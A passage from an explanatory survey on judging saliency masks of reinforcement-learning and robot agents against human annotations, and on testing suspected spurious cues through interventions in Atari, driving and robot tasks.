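Even a mask that describes an agent perfectly doesn't show which objects or regions matter for the task. Researchers need an *annotation* for that, a label that comes from outside the agent. If a person colours in the regions that matter on the agent's input image, researchers can compare the annotation with the mask pixel by pixel.

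In 2020, Shi and colleagues compared masks from SSINet, their action-matching method, with human annotations in the driving simulator Duckietown. They marked the line at the right edge of the road and the dashed line in the centre by hand as the true features. The simulator rewards the car for staying near the middle of the right lane, which lies between these lines, and human drivers use the same lines.

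### Two scores for a mask

Shi and colleagues scored each mask in two ways:

*feature overlapping rate* = annotated pixels that the mask keeps / all annotated pixels

*background elimination rate* = background pixels that the mask removes / all background pixels

The background is everything outside the annotated features. A mask that lets the whole image through scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and a blank mask scores the reverse. A useful mask must score well on both, so the researchers also multiplied the two scores together.

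A 120 × 160 Duckietown image has 19,200 pixels. Suppose the annotated lines cover 1,200 of them and the background covers the other 18,000. If a mask keeps 1,080 line pixels and 3,600 background pixels, its feature overlapping rate is 1,080/1,200, or 0.9. Its background elimination rate is 14,400/18,000, or 0.8, and the product of the two rates is 0.72.

Shi and colleagues tested whether agreement with the annotation correlates with good driving. They fitted several masks to one frozen agent, varying only α, the penalty on mask size. They scored each mask on ten images from the training map, then had the agent drive on four maps while seeing only the masked image. The table gives the R² between each score and the agent's average return, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

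| Score | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background elimination rate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Feature overlapping rate | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Product of the two | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

AUC is the chance that a random annotated pixel has a higher weight than a random background pixel, so it needs no cut-off between kept and removed pixels. F1 combines the feature overlapping rate with the share of kept pixels that are annotated. In the example above, that share is only 1,080 out of 4,680, which lowers F1 to 0.37. All five rows use the same masks and annotation, so the apparent value of the annotation depends heavily on the formula.

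The correlation is also easier to obtain than it looks. Raising α shrinks the mask, which tends to lower one score and raise the other, so their product peaks at a medium mask size. If the agent also drives best with a medium-sized mask, the product will correlate with its return.

Every mask explained the same agent, so the result doesn't show that agents with human-like masks drive better. It also doesn't show that high-scoring masks are the most accurate, because leaving out the agent's faults can increase both a mask's return and its agreement with the annotation.

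In a second test, Shi and colleagues compared different agents. Agents trained with the SAC and TD3 algorithms had masks that covered nearly all of the annotated lines but also much of the background. These agents drifted sideways in their lane, while an agent trained with PPO had a cleaner mask and drove more smoothly. Five network designs showed a similar pattern. These comparisons involve few agents, and because SSINet reuses part of the agent's network to produce the mask, a different design could change the quality of the mask as well as the agent's behaviour.

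### A small cue in a large background

Suppose the image in the example also contains a 300-pixel scoreboard. If the mask keeps the whole scoreboard instead of removing it, the background elimination rate falls from 0.8 to 0.783 and the product from 0.72 to about 0.705. The 3,600 background pixels that the mask already kept lower the rate by 0.2, twelve times as much, even if they show only grass beside the road.

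An auditor looking for shortcuts would usually worry more about the scoreboard than about the grass. But a mask that kept only the lines and the scoreboard would look almost perfect, with a background elimination rate of 0.983.

One solution is to divide the background into named regions and report the share of each region that the mask keeps. The scoreboard would then show 100 per cent, against about 20 per cent for the rest of the background. This takes more labelling, and someone has to think to list the scoreboard as its own region.

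The feature overlapping rate can also give an accurate mask a low score. The lane-line tests by Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent may hardly need the centre line. If that line made up half of the annotated pixels, a mask that correctly left it out would score at most 0.5.

### Objects instead of hand-drawn regions

Object detection can supply annotations without a person marking every image. In 2025, Blüml and colleagues used it to filter what Atari agents see, drawing a box around every object and removing everything outside the boxes. In their experiments, the boxes came from OCAtari, software that reads object positions from the game's memory.

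They trained agents on four kinds of mask. An object mask keeps each object's appearance, while a binary mask turns each object's box white. A class mask gives each type of object its own shade, and a plane mask puts each type in a separate image. For comparison, they trained agents on ordinary pixels and on a list of object properties, such as position and size. The table gives average scores in two games and in altered versions of them.

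| Input | Pong, lazy opponent | Pong, hidden opponent | River Raid | River Raid, changed river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4 | – | 7,849 | 6,689 |
| Object masks | 20 | 21 | 7,939 | 2,904 |
| Binary masks | 11 | 21 | 8,077 | 2,705 |
| Class masks | 8 | 21 | 8,160 | 2,833 |
| Planes | 12 | 21 | 7,954 | 2,932 |
| List of properties | −21 | −21 | – | – |

All six kinds of agent scored a perfect 21 in ordinary Pong. The spurious cue is the opponent's paddle, which every mask keeps because it is an object, so the masks reduced reliance on the cue without hiding it. Blüml and colleagues suggest this is because image-processing networks favour things that are close together, and the ball touches the agent's own paddle. That doesn't explain why the pixel agent, which has the same kind of network, did so much worse. The agents with a list of properties had the same object labels and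 lost every point to the lazy opponent. Some results are also uncertain, as there were three training runs per input. For binary masks against the lazy opponent, the reported interval runs from −2 to 20.

An annotation can push agents into a shortcut by removing a feature relevant to the goal, as happened in River Raid. The player flies along a river, but the software doesn't count the river as an object, so the masks removed it. The masked agents still did well in the standard game, which Blüml and colleagues explain by noting that an agent can learn the river's course by playing. When the researchers changed the course, the masked agents scored less than half as much as the pixel agent.

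In the other tests too, masks protected agents fairly well against changes in appearance, such as recoloured objects, but not against changes in the rules of the game.

### Letting people delete concepts

A person can also tell an agent what to ignore. In their 2024 work on readable agents, Delfosse and colleagues let users delete information at several levels. For Pong, a user could remove an object such as the score display, a property such as colour, or a relation such as the vertical distance between the two paddles. The right choice depends on the game, since colour is useless in Pong but separates dangerous ghosts from vulnerable ones in Ms. Pac-Man.

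Deleting the opponent stopped agents from using the Pong shortcut, but the ordinary score barely changed, from 17.2 without human guidance to 17.5 with it. In Boxing, guided agents scored 69.0, while unguided agents scored 97.1. The guidance in some games also included extra rewards, so these scores don't isolate the effect of deleting concepts. The Boxing result does show that guidance based on what people consider important can make an agent perform worse.

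The researchers also had to read the agent's decision tree to know which object to delete. Someone asked in advance to list the relevant objects in Pong would probably have included the opponent.

### Objects found without labels

Software can also group parts of an image into objects without labels. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called OREO. A network first learns to compress each image into a grid whose cells each hold one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. A policy then learns to imitate an expert while OREO repeatedly picks codes at random and blanks out every cell that has them. No single object is always available, so the policy has to learn to use more than one.

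Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the expert's previous action drawn on the screen, a cue that de Haan and colleagues had introduced. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, ordinary imitation averaged 73.2 and OREO averaged 105.6. Blanking out random square blocks, instead of objects as OREO does, averaged 91.7, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on finding objects. In the driving simulator CARLA, OREO raised the share of successful journeys on a navigation task from 17 to 36 per cent.

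OREO treats the planted number and the ball alike, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify which object causes the expert's actions, so it can't serve as a standard for judging a mask. Its groups could still be used to divide the background into regions for scoring a mask. People wouldn't have to draw the regions themselves, though they would still have to decide which ones matter.

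Simple human knowledge was enough to deal with one cue, the score in Pong. Imitators trained on ordinary Pong images played poorly whether or not the score was visible. When Park and colleagues covered the score during training, the imitators could play both with and without it.

### Where experts look

An expert's eye movements can mark relevant regions without the expert having to describe them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people's gaze while they played Atari games and drove in CARLA. To make a mask for one frame, they put a blurred spot at each point where the person looked around that time. In the Atari games, a spot's strength is

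0.7ʲ,

where *j* is the number of frames between the look and the current frame. A look three frames away therefore counts about a third as much as a current one. The mask includes later frames too, because people often look at an object shortly before it matters. Adding up the spots favours places where the gaze rested over places it only passed.

The method, GABRIL, uses this gaze mask as a training target. While the policy learns to copy the expert's actions, an extra loss penalises differences between the mask and a map of activity in the policy's last image-processing layer. The policy still receives the whole image and needs no gaze data after training.

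Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL improved on ordinary imitation by an average of 13.0 per cent. When the previous action was drawn on the screen, the improvement was 27.1 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent for OREO and 29.3 per cent for the two methods combined. In CARLA, the driving score rose by about 8 per cent, but this result is based on only one trained model per method.

The larger gain with the planted cue suggests that gaze helps against it, but individual games differ.

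| Training | Demon Attack, no cue | Demon Attack, with cue | Q*bert, no cue | Q*bert, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 734 | 263 | 8,646 | 3,597 |
| GABRIL | 1,123 | 437 | 9,306 | 5,840 |

In Q*bert, the cue reduced ordinary imitation's score by 58 per cent and GABRIL's by only 37 per cent. In Demon Attack, it reduced both scores by more than 60 per cent. GABRIL improved the Demon Attack agent's general performance but hardly reduced its vulnerability to the cue.

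The argument for the method depends on an expert looking at the same places even when irrelevant features change. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this sometimes fails, because even experts get distracted. They also note that the method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

### Asking a language model what matters

A language model can supply annotations from a written instruction. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm how people wanted it to carry a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Each demonstration came with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A single demonstration is consistent with many goals, since a path that avoids the laptop may happen to pass close to the person.

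The robot's observation was a list of 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the objects. GPT-4o read the instruction and marked each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). Hwang and colleagues then trained a model of the person's reward with an extra loss,

λ Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) | *r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*) |.

Here *m*ⱼ is the mark for number *j*, *r*(*s*) is the predicted reward, and *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same observation with random noise added to number *j*. The constant λ sets the weight of this loss. If the laptop's position is irrelevant and moving it changes the predicted reward from 5 to 7, the loss contains a term of 2λ. The term disappears if the position is relevant.

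How well the model marked the relevant numbers depended on the instruction. In the table, precision is the share of marked numbers that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that the model marked.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 |

An ambiguous instruction might say only "Stay away". GPT-5 clarified such instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. Its answers included the right instruction 76.4 per cent of the time. Clarifying the instructions raised precision but slightly lowered recall.

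With these marks, the reward model agreed with the person's true preferences up to 15 per cent more often than a model that only received the instruction. The model without marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting every number marked irrelevant to 0. This worked with correct marks but poorly with those from GPT-4o, because a wrong mark removed information the model needed. The extra loss only discourages the model from using those numbers, so the demonstrations can partly correct a wrong mark.

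### Human masks for robot models

*Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict human annotations for robot tasks. A person clicks on the relevant objects in one frame of a video. One program turns the clicks into outlines, and another carries the outlines through the remaining frames. From these examples, the network learns to produce a mask from a camera image and an instruction. The mask covers the objects, the robot and other regions needed for the action. Because the network learns from human annotations, its masks reflect what annotators considered relevant, not what any robot model uses.

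Sun and colleagues used the predicted masks while fine-tuning robot models. They added a loss that compared the mask with where each model attended in the image. After training, the robot ran without the mask network.

Before training with this loss, they also compared the models' attention with masks labelled by a human expert. For π₀.₅, the overlap was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model succeeded in 83 per cent of familiar simulated scenes on average. A model can therefore perform well even when its attention overlaps little with human masks. Attention also differs from a relevance mask, since a network can put weight on a region that doesn't affect its action.

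The new loss raised the overlap to 0.93. Because the loss was designed to do this, the success rates are more informative than the increase in overlap. The table gives averages for π₀.₅ over eight simulated and five real tasks.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With human-based masks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, familiar scenes | 83 | 88 |
| Simulator, extra objects | 41 | 71 |
| Real robot, familiar scenes | 60 | 69 |
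| Real robot, changed scenes | 27 | 53 |

Three other robot models also improved on all eight simulated tasks when extra objects were present. Sun and colleagues attribute the original failures to shortcuts, but most of the changes added objects that were absent from training, so those objects can't have been spurious cues. They may instead have disrupted the robot's behaviour because they were unfamiliar. A crossed test would check for shortcuts more directly. This matters especially because, in Gerigk and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ could keep following a visual cue even after training had penalised its attention to the image.

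Training the model on the human masks also conflicted with training it on the demonstrations. At 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, reducing the attention loss would have worked against learning the right action. Sun and colleagues removed the conflicting part of the update at those steps, and training became unstable without this correction.

### What annotations cost

The methods shift the work to different places.

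| Source | What people or software supply | Reported scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Lane lines marked by hand | Ten images for each average score |
| Blüml and colleagues | Object positions from game memory | 2–4 hours of training per run for most masks, 6–10 for planes |
| Delfosse and colleagues | Concepts for a person to delete | A separate choice for each game |
| Park and colleagues | Groups of image cells, without labels | 6 hours of training instead of 3 |
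| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Recorded gaze | 1,160 minutes of Atari and 71 of driving |
| Hwang and colleagues | Marks from a language model | An instruction for every demonstration |
| Sun and colleagues | Clicks on key frames | Software labels the rest of each video |

The amount of human data can sometimes be reduced. In two Atari games, GABRIL still performed reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the demonstrations. Reading object positions from the game's memory needs no labelling during training, but it is easy to overlook that this works only for games the software supports. When Delfosse and colleagues simulated a less reliable detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced others by a few pixels, agents coped well in most games, with Kangaroo the exception.

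### When the annotation is wrong

Because the annotation sets the standard, mistakes in it matter, and their effect depends on its use.

If an annotation is used to filter the agent's input, leaving out a needed feature does the most damage, as with the river. Marking too many features is the greater danger when the annotation is used to judge the agent's mask, because any weight the mask puts on a wrongly marked cue will look legitimate. With clear instructions, GPT-4o never missed a relevant number, which is what a filter needs. But about one in five of the numbers it marked was unnecessary, and an auditor who trusted its marks could overlook an agent that relied on one of those unnecessary numbers.

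A mask can disagree with a human annotation for several reasons. If the mask keeps something the annotation leaves out, the agent may be using a spurious cue, or the annotator may have missed something useful. If the mask drops an annotated feature, the agent may be ignoring part of its task, it may not need the feature, or the feature may be redundant with another cue that the mask kept.

High agreement with human annotations can also mislead. Suppose an annotator marks both paddles and the ball in Pong, with 64 pixels for each paddle and 8 for the ball. An agent that follows its opponent instead of the ball could produce a mask that keeps only the paddles. This mask would have a feature overlapping rate of 128/136, or 0.94, and a perfect background elimination rate. Scoring each object separately would give 1 for each paddle and 0 for the ball.

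## How can a suspicion raised by a mask be tested?

Researchers can test a suspicion raised by a mask by changing one feature, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Such a change is called an *intervention*, and early studies of saliency maps rarely included one.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents. These papers made 46 claims. In every claim they took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

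Researchers changed the game in two of the three experiments. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps suggested that an agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent made its usual moves and left the extra pellet uneaten. In Space Invaders, they inverted the formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third experiment, they only watched more play of a Seaquest agent that seemed not to have learned to surface when oxygen was low. These further games confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation.

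Some of the other claims were hard to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. It is unclear what observation could refute this. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed form for such claims: a named feature is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. In Breakout, for example, the claim could be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel through them, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there.

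The claim that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels was tested by shifting the bricks sideways. The saliency around the tunnel became weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, so the saliency depended on location as well as on the tunnel. But the test didn't measure where the agent sent the ball, so the agent could still have been aiming at tunnels.

### Changing the score in Amidar

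Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers passages while avoiding enemies. In the saliency maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Because the game has no randomness, an agent could learn which way to turn at each score. To test whether the agent did this, Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways and followed the agent for up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the correlation between the resulting changes in reward and changes in the score's saliency, both relative to normal play.

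| Change to the displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

All four changes affected the reward over time, usually because the agent died early. The damage was clearest for the two changes that made the score jump, the resets and the random numbers. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern under all four changes. Even the strongest correlation, 0.274, accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance.

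The paper's text describes all but one of the four correlations as statistically insignificant, but its detailed results show that three are significant. This discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because a weak correlation easily becomes significant over 1,000 steps, and successive steps in a game aren't independent.

The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score changed how the agent played. But it didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would do harm. Atrey and colleagues also compared the altered games only with normal play, so part of the effect could come from unfamiliar digits on the screen, which leaves some doubt about how much the score itself mattered.

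The researchers also tested whether enemies were more salient when close to the player, as they seemed to be in the maps. For one of the five enemies, distance and saliency had a correlation of −0.275 in recordings of normal play, but only −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. A map can suggest a hypothesis about the agent, but an experiment is needed to establish it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which lists 32 works on saliency maps, still refers readers to Atrey and colleagues' paper for a detailed analysis.

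### Does this apply to learned masks?

Atrey and colleagues tested three kinds of saliency map but no learned masks. A mask has the advantage that one can check directly whether the visible part of the input is enough to reproduce the agent's action.

This check doesn't show what the agent would do if the visible part were different. In Amidar, a mask could keep the score under all four changes, since the agent may need the digits whatever they are. The mask would then be as uninformative about the drop in reward as the saliency maps were. The conclusion therefore also applies to any claim about how an agent uses a marked region.

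It carries over less to content that a built-in mask removes completely, because the policy can't use the removed content unless the mask's shape conveys that information.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Blotting out pixels is the easiest intervention, but the agent may simply be responding to an unnatural picture. Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game instead and letting the game draw the new picture. They distinguish three kinds of change:

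- A *distortion* changes pixels without changing the state of the game, as blurring does.
- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but keeps the feature under study, as when the bricks in Breakout are mirrored with the tunnel intact.
- A *fat-hand* change is meant to alter one thing but also alters something else that matters, like a thick finger pressing two keys at once. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position.

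In the side-scrolling game, turning back the clock could be a fat-hand change, because it would also give the character more time to finish the level. A better test would change only the number on the display.

Changing the state requires access to the game's internals. To make the "lazy" opponent in Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, their program kept the opponent still by overwriting its vertical position with the previous value.

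Software can help find the right memory cells, but it can make the same mistake as the agent. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that looks for simple equations linking on-screen objects to the game's memory. In Pong, the program correctly found the ball's speed, but it also used that number for the opponent's speed because the two nearly always match. The opponent's true rule is more complicated. Dillies and colleagues suggest that the program could correct itself by changing the ball's speed and checking whether the opponent's movement changes too. They add that methods for automatically detecting spurious correlations are still underexplored.

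### A control region

A change anywhere on the screen might disturb an agent, so a test also needs a comparison with agents that focus less on the changed feature. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes this comparison in Breakout. Agents trained with the algorithms DQN and QR-DQN ended up with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the bricks were recoloured, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the change had almost no effect on the A2C and PPO agents.

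In a control test, recolouring the score display and the wall above, which together have about as many pixels as the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The damage therefore came from changing the bricks rather than from the number of pixels changed. Three other saliency methods also showed DQN and QR-DQN relying heavily on the bricks. The method needs someone to label the objects first.

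An agent trained without the cue is another useful control. In the web-search tests by Yang and colleagues, adding a tag raised unnecessary searches by 39.2 percentage points in the model trained with it, but by only 1.4 points in a model that had the same training without it. The tag's wording alone therefore can't explain the effect.

### Checking that the task is still possible

An agent may also fail after a change because the change made the task harder or impossible. Delfosse and colleagues dealt with this by having people play the altered games. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, used other policies for the comparison. Their method works on agents that receive a short list of features and has four steps:

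1. Find the *critical states*, those the agent values more highly than any state it can reach in one step. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. In each critical state, set one feature at a time to a different value, and keep only the changes that lead to unfamiliar states. With the threshold used in the paper, these are states the agent visited at most once in its recorded play.
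3. Train one network to act with different sets of features, as de Haan and colleagues did for imitation learning.
4. Run the original policy and the new policies from each altered state for a few steps. If the original fails and a policy without some feature succeeds, flag the state.

The fourth step separates a shortcut from an impossible task, because no policy could succeed if the task were impossible.

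Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on agents they had trained to use a spurious cue. In one test, a taxi carries passengers across a five-by-five grid, and a description of the passenger usually indicates the destination. The agent relied on the description and ignored the destination. The method found 16 critical states and flagged four of them, one drop-off for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter.

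In the other test, an agent drove behind another vehicle towards a traffic light and copied that vehicle's actions. The method flagged one of two critical states, in which the light is red but the vehicle ahead drives on. A policy that ignored the other vehicle's action stopped correctly. But that policy couldn't drive the whole route, because the agent needs to know what the vehicle ahead is doing to avoid hitting it. So a feature can be a misleading cue in one state and necessary in another.

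When Gajcin and Dusparic retrained both agents to use the proposed features in the problem states, the method flagged nothing. They call the work exploratory. Several steps were manual, and they considered only three or four sets of features per task. An image has far too many pixels to search this way, but a mask could suggest a few regions to hide. Selecting only critical states can also leave out important moments. An agent about to jump over a pit may value the far side more than its present position, and the method would then not select the moment before the jump as critical.

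### Hiding the cue and training again

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) hides the parts of each image that a trained classifier relies on, then trains the classifier further. The method makes a heat map for every training image and blacks out the pixels whose heat-map values are more than two standard deviations above that map's average. The classifier then trains on the masked images for one pass through the data, at a low learning rate. The paper reports that training for longer made the classifier forget what it had learned before.

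They first tested this on handwritten digits, with a blue square in the corner of 99 per cent of the images in one class and 1 per cent of those in the other. The method did much better than ordinary training when the test images reversed this pattern. It also did much better than blacking out random areas, so the choice of region mattered. The table shows the results for two sets of photographs. In both, the hardest group is the images that go against the usual correlation.

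| Task | Accuracy | Ordinary training (%) | MaskTune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, correlated with gender | Hardest group | 47.2 | 78.0 |
| Hair colour, correlated with gender | Average | 95.6 | 91.3 |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Hardest group | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | Average | 94.0 | 93.0 |

Before running the bird test, the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed images that showed both kinds of bird. In earlier work, ordinary training had reached 60 per cent accuracy on the hardest group, so cleaning the data may have helped more than MaskTune did.

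The method hides whatever the classifier found first, whether or not it is spurious. In the side-scrolling game, an agent that jumps by the timer could learn to use the pit once the timer is hidden, but an agent that already uses the pit could learn to use the timer if the pit is hidden. Retraining can therefore show that other features are enough for the task, but someone still has to judge which features are the right ones. Retraining also produces a new agent, as it did when Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard in Sonic during training, so it gives only indirect evidence about the original.

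Comparing the old and new versions can be more useful than examining either alone. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues showed that, for a simple linear model in which the original version uses the hidden feature, the two versions agree on a new example only if that feature has its usual relation to the visible ones. An auditor could therefore look for frames where the two agents choose different actions, since the cue and the goal may conflict there.

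Later work suggests that hiding the cue matters more than the extra training. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers trained all the layers of a chest X-ray model for another 15 passes without hiding anything. The model had relied on corner annotations in 123 images before this training, and it still relied on them in 121 of those images afterwards.

*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) builds masks into an image classifier instead of hiding regions afterwards, and tests this on a version of the bird photographs in which the background always matches the bird during training. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 39.6 per cent to between 73.6 and 78.1 per cent, depending on the settings. With one setting it reached 77.1 per cent while the share of the heat map that fell on the bird stayed at 57.2 per cent, so a classifier's behaviour can change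 greatly without changing this measure.

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the opposite approach to MaskTune. It uses a heat map from a frozen driving agent to decide which regions matter, keeps those regions intact and varies the appearance of the rest. This could make a new agent more robust if the frozen agent uses the road, but it would also leave intact any spurious cue the frozen agent relies on.

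### A procedure for one suspicion

These studies can be combined into a procedure for testing a single suspected cue. The example uses the side-scrolling game, and all its numbers are invented.

1. **Fit several masks.** Use different random starting weights, different penalties on mask size, and both action matching and reward matching. Suppose eight out of ten masks mark the top-left corner of the screen. This makes a fault in one mask network a less likely explanation, though all the masks could share a fault.
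2. **Name the marked region.** "The timer" is a better name than "the top-left corner", which might also contain clouds.
3. **State a prediction that could fail.** For example, if the timer reads 37 instead of 12 at a pit, the agent will often fail to jump. Decide in advance how large the effect has to be.
4. **Change only that region.** Take 200 frames from just before a pit and have the game redraw each one with a different number on the timer. The agent's action changes in 60 per cent of them.
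5. **Change a control region of equal size.** Alter the same number of pixels by a similar amount in a patch of sky that the masks leave out. The action changes in 5 per cent of the frames. For comparison, replace the next obstacle, the pit, with flat ground. The action changes in 10 per cent.
6. **Test the agent where the cue and the goal conflict.** Show it a pit when the timer doesn't read 12, and flat ground when it does.

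Changing the timer alters the action in 55 percentage points more frames than changing the sky, so the agent's choice depends on the timer. It is just as worrying that removing the pit has only slightly more effect than changing the sky, since removing it should nearly always stop a good player from jumping.

In 40 per cent of the frames, the new timer reading made no difference. The agent may be using something else there, or the new reading may call for the same action. The sixth step helps to separate these possibilities, because agents with different rules would respond differently:

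| Situation | Uses the pit | Uses the timer | Jumps for either | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit, timer at 12 | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps | Jumps |
| Pit, timer at 37 | Jumps | Runs | Jumps | Runs |
| Flat ground, timer at 12 | Runs | Jumps | Jumps | Runs |
| Flat ground, timer at 37 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Training contains only the first and last situations, in which all four agents act alike. The two middle situations distinguish the agents, much as crossed tests do for robots. The test should continue even if the fourth step finds no effect, because an agent that jumps for either cue still jumps at the pit when the timer changes. Its use of the timer shows only on flat ground.

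The agent has never seen the two middle situations, so some of its responses may come from confusion rather than from a rule. A consistent pattern is stronger evidence than a drop in score. An agent that regularly jumps on flat ground when the timer reads 12, and not at other readings, is following the timer.

Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work poorly with agents that have memory, because these agents can remember earlier changes. Each trial should therefore start from the same saved point, with both the game and the agent's memory restored. If the agent counts its steps in memory, the auditor would have to alter that count as well as the timer.
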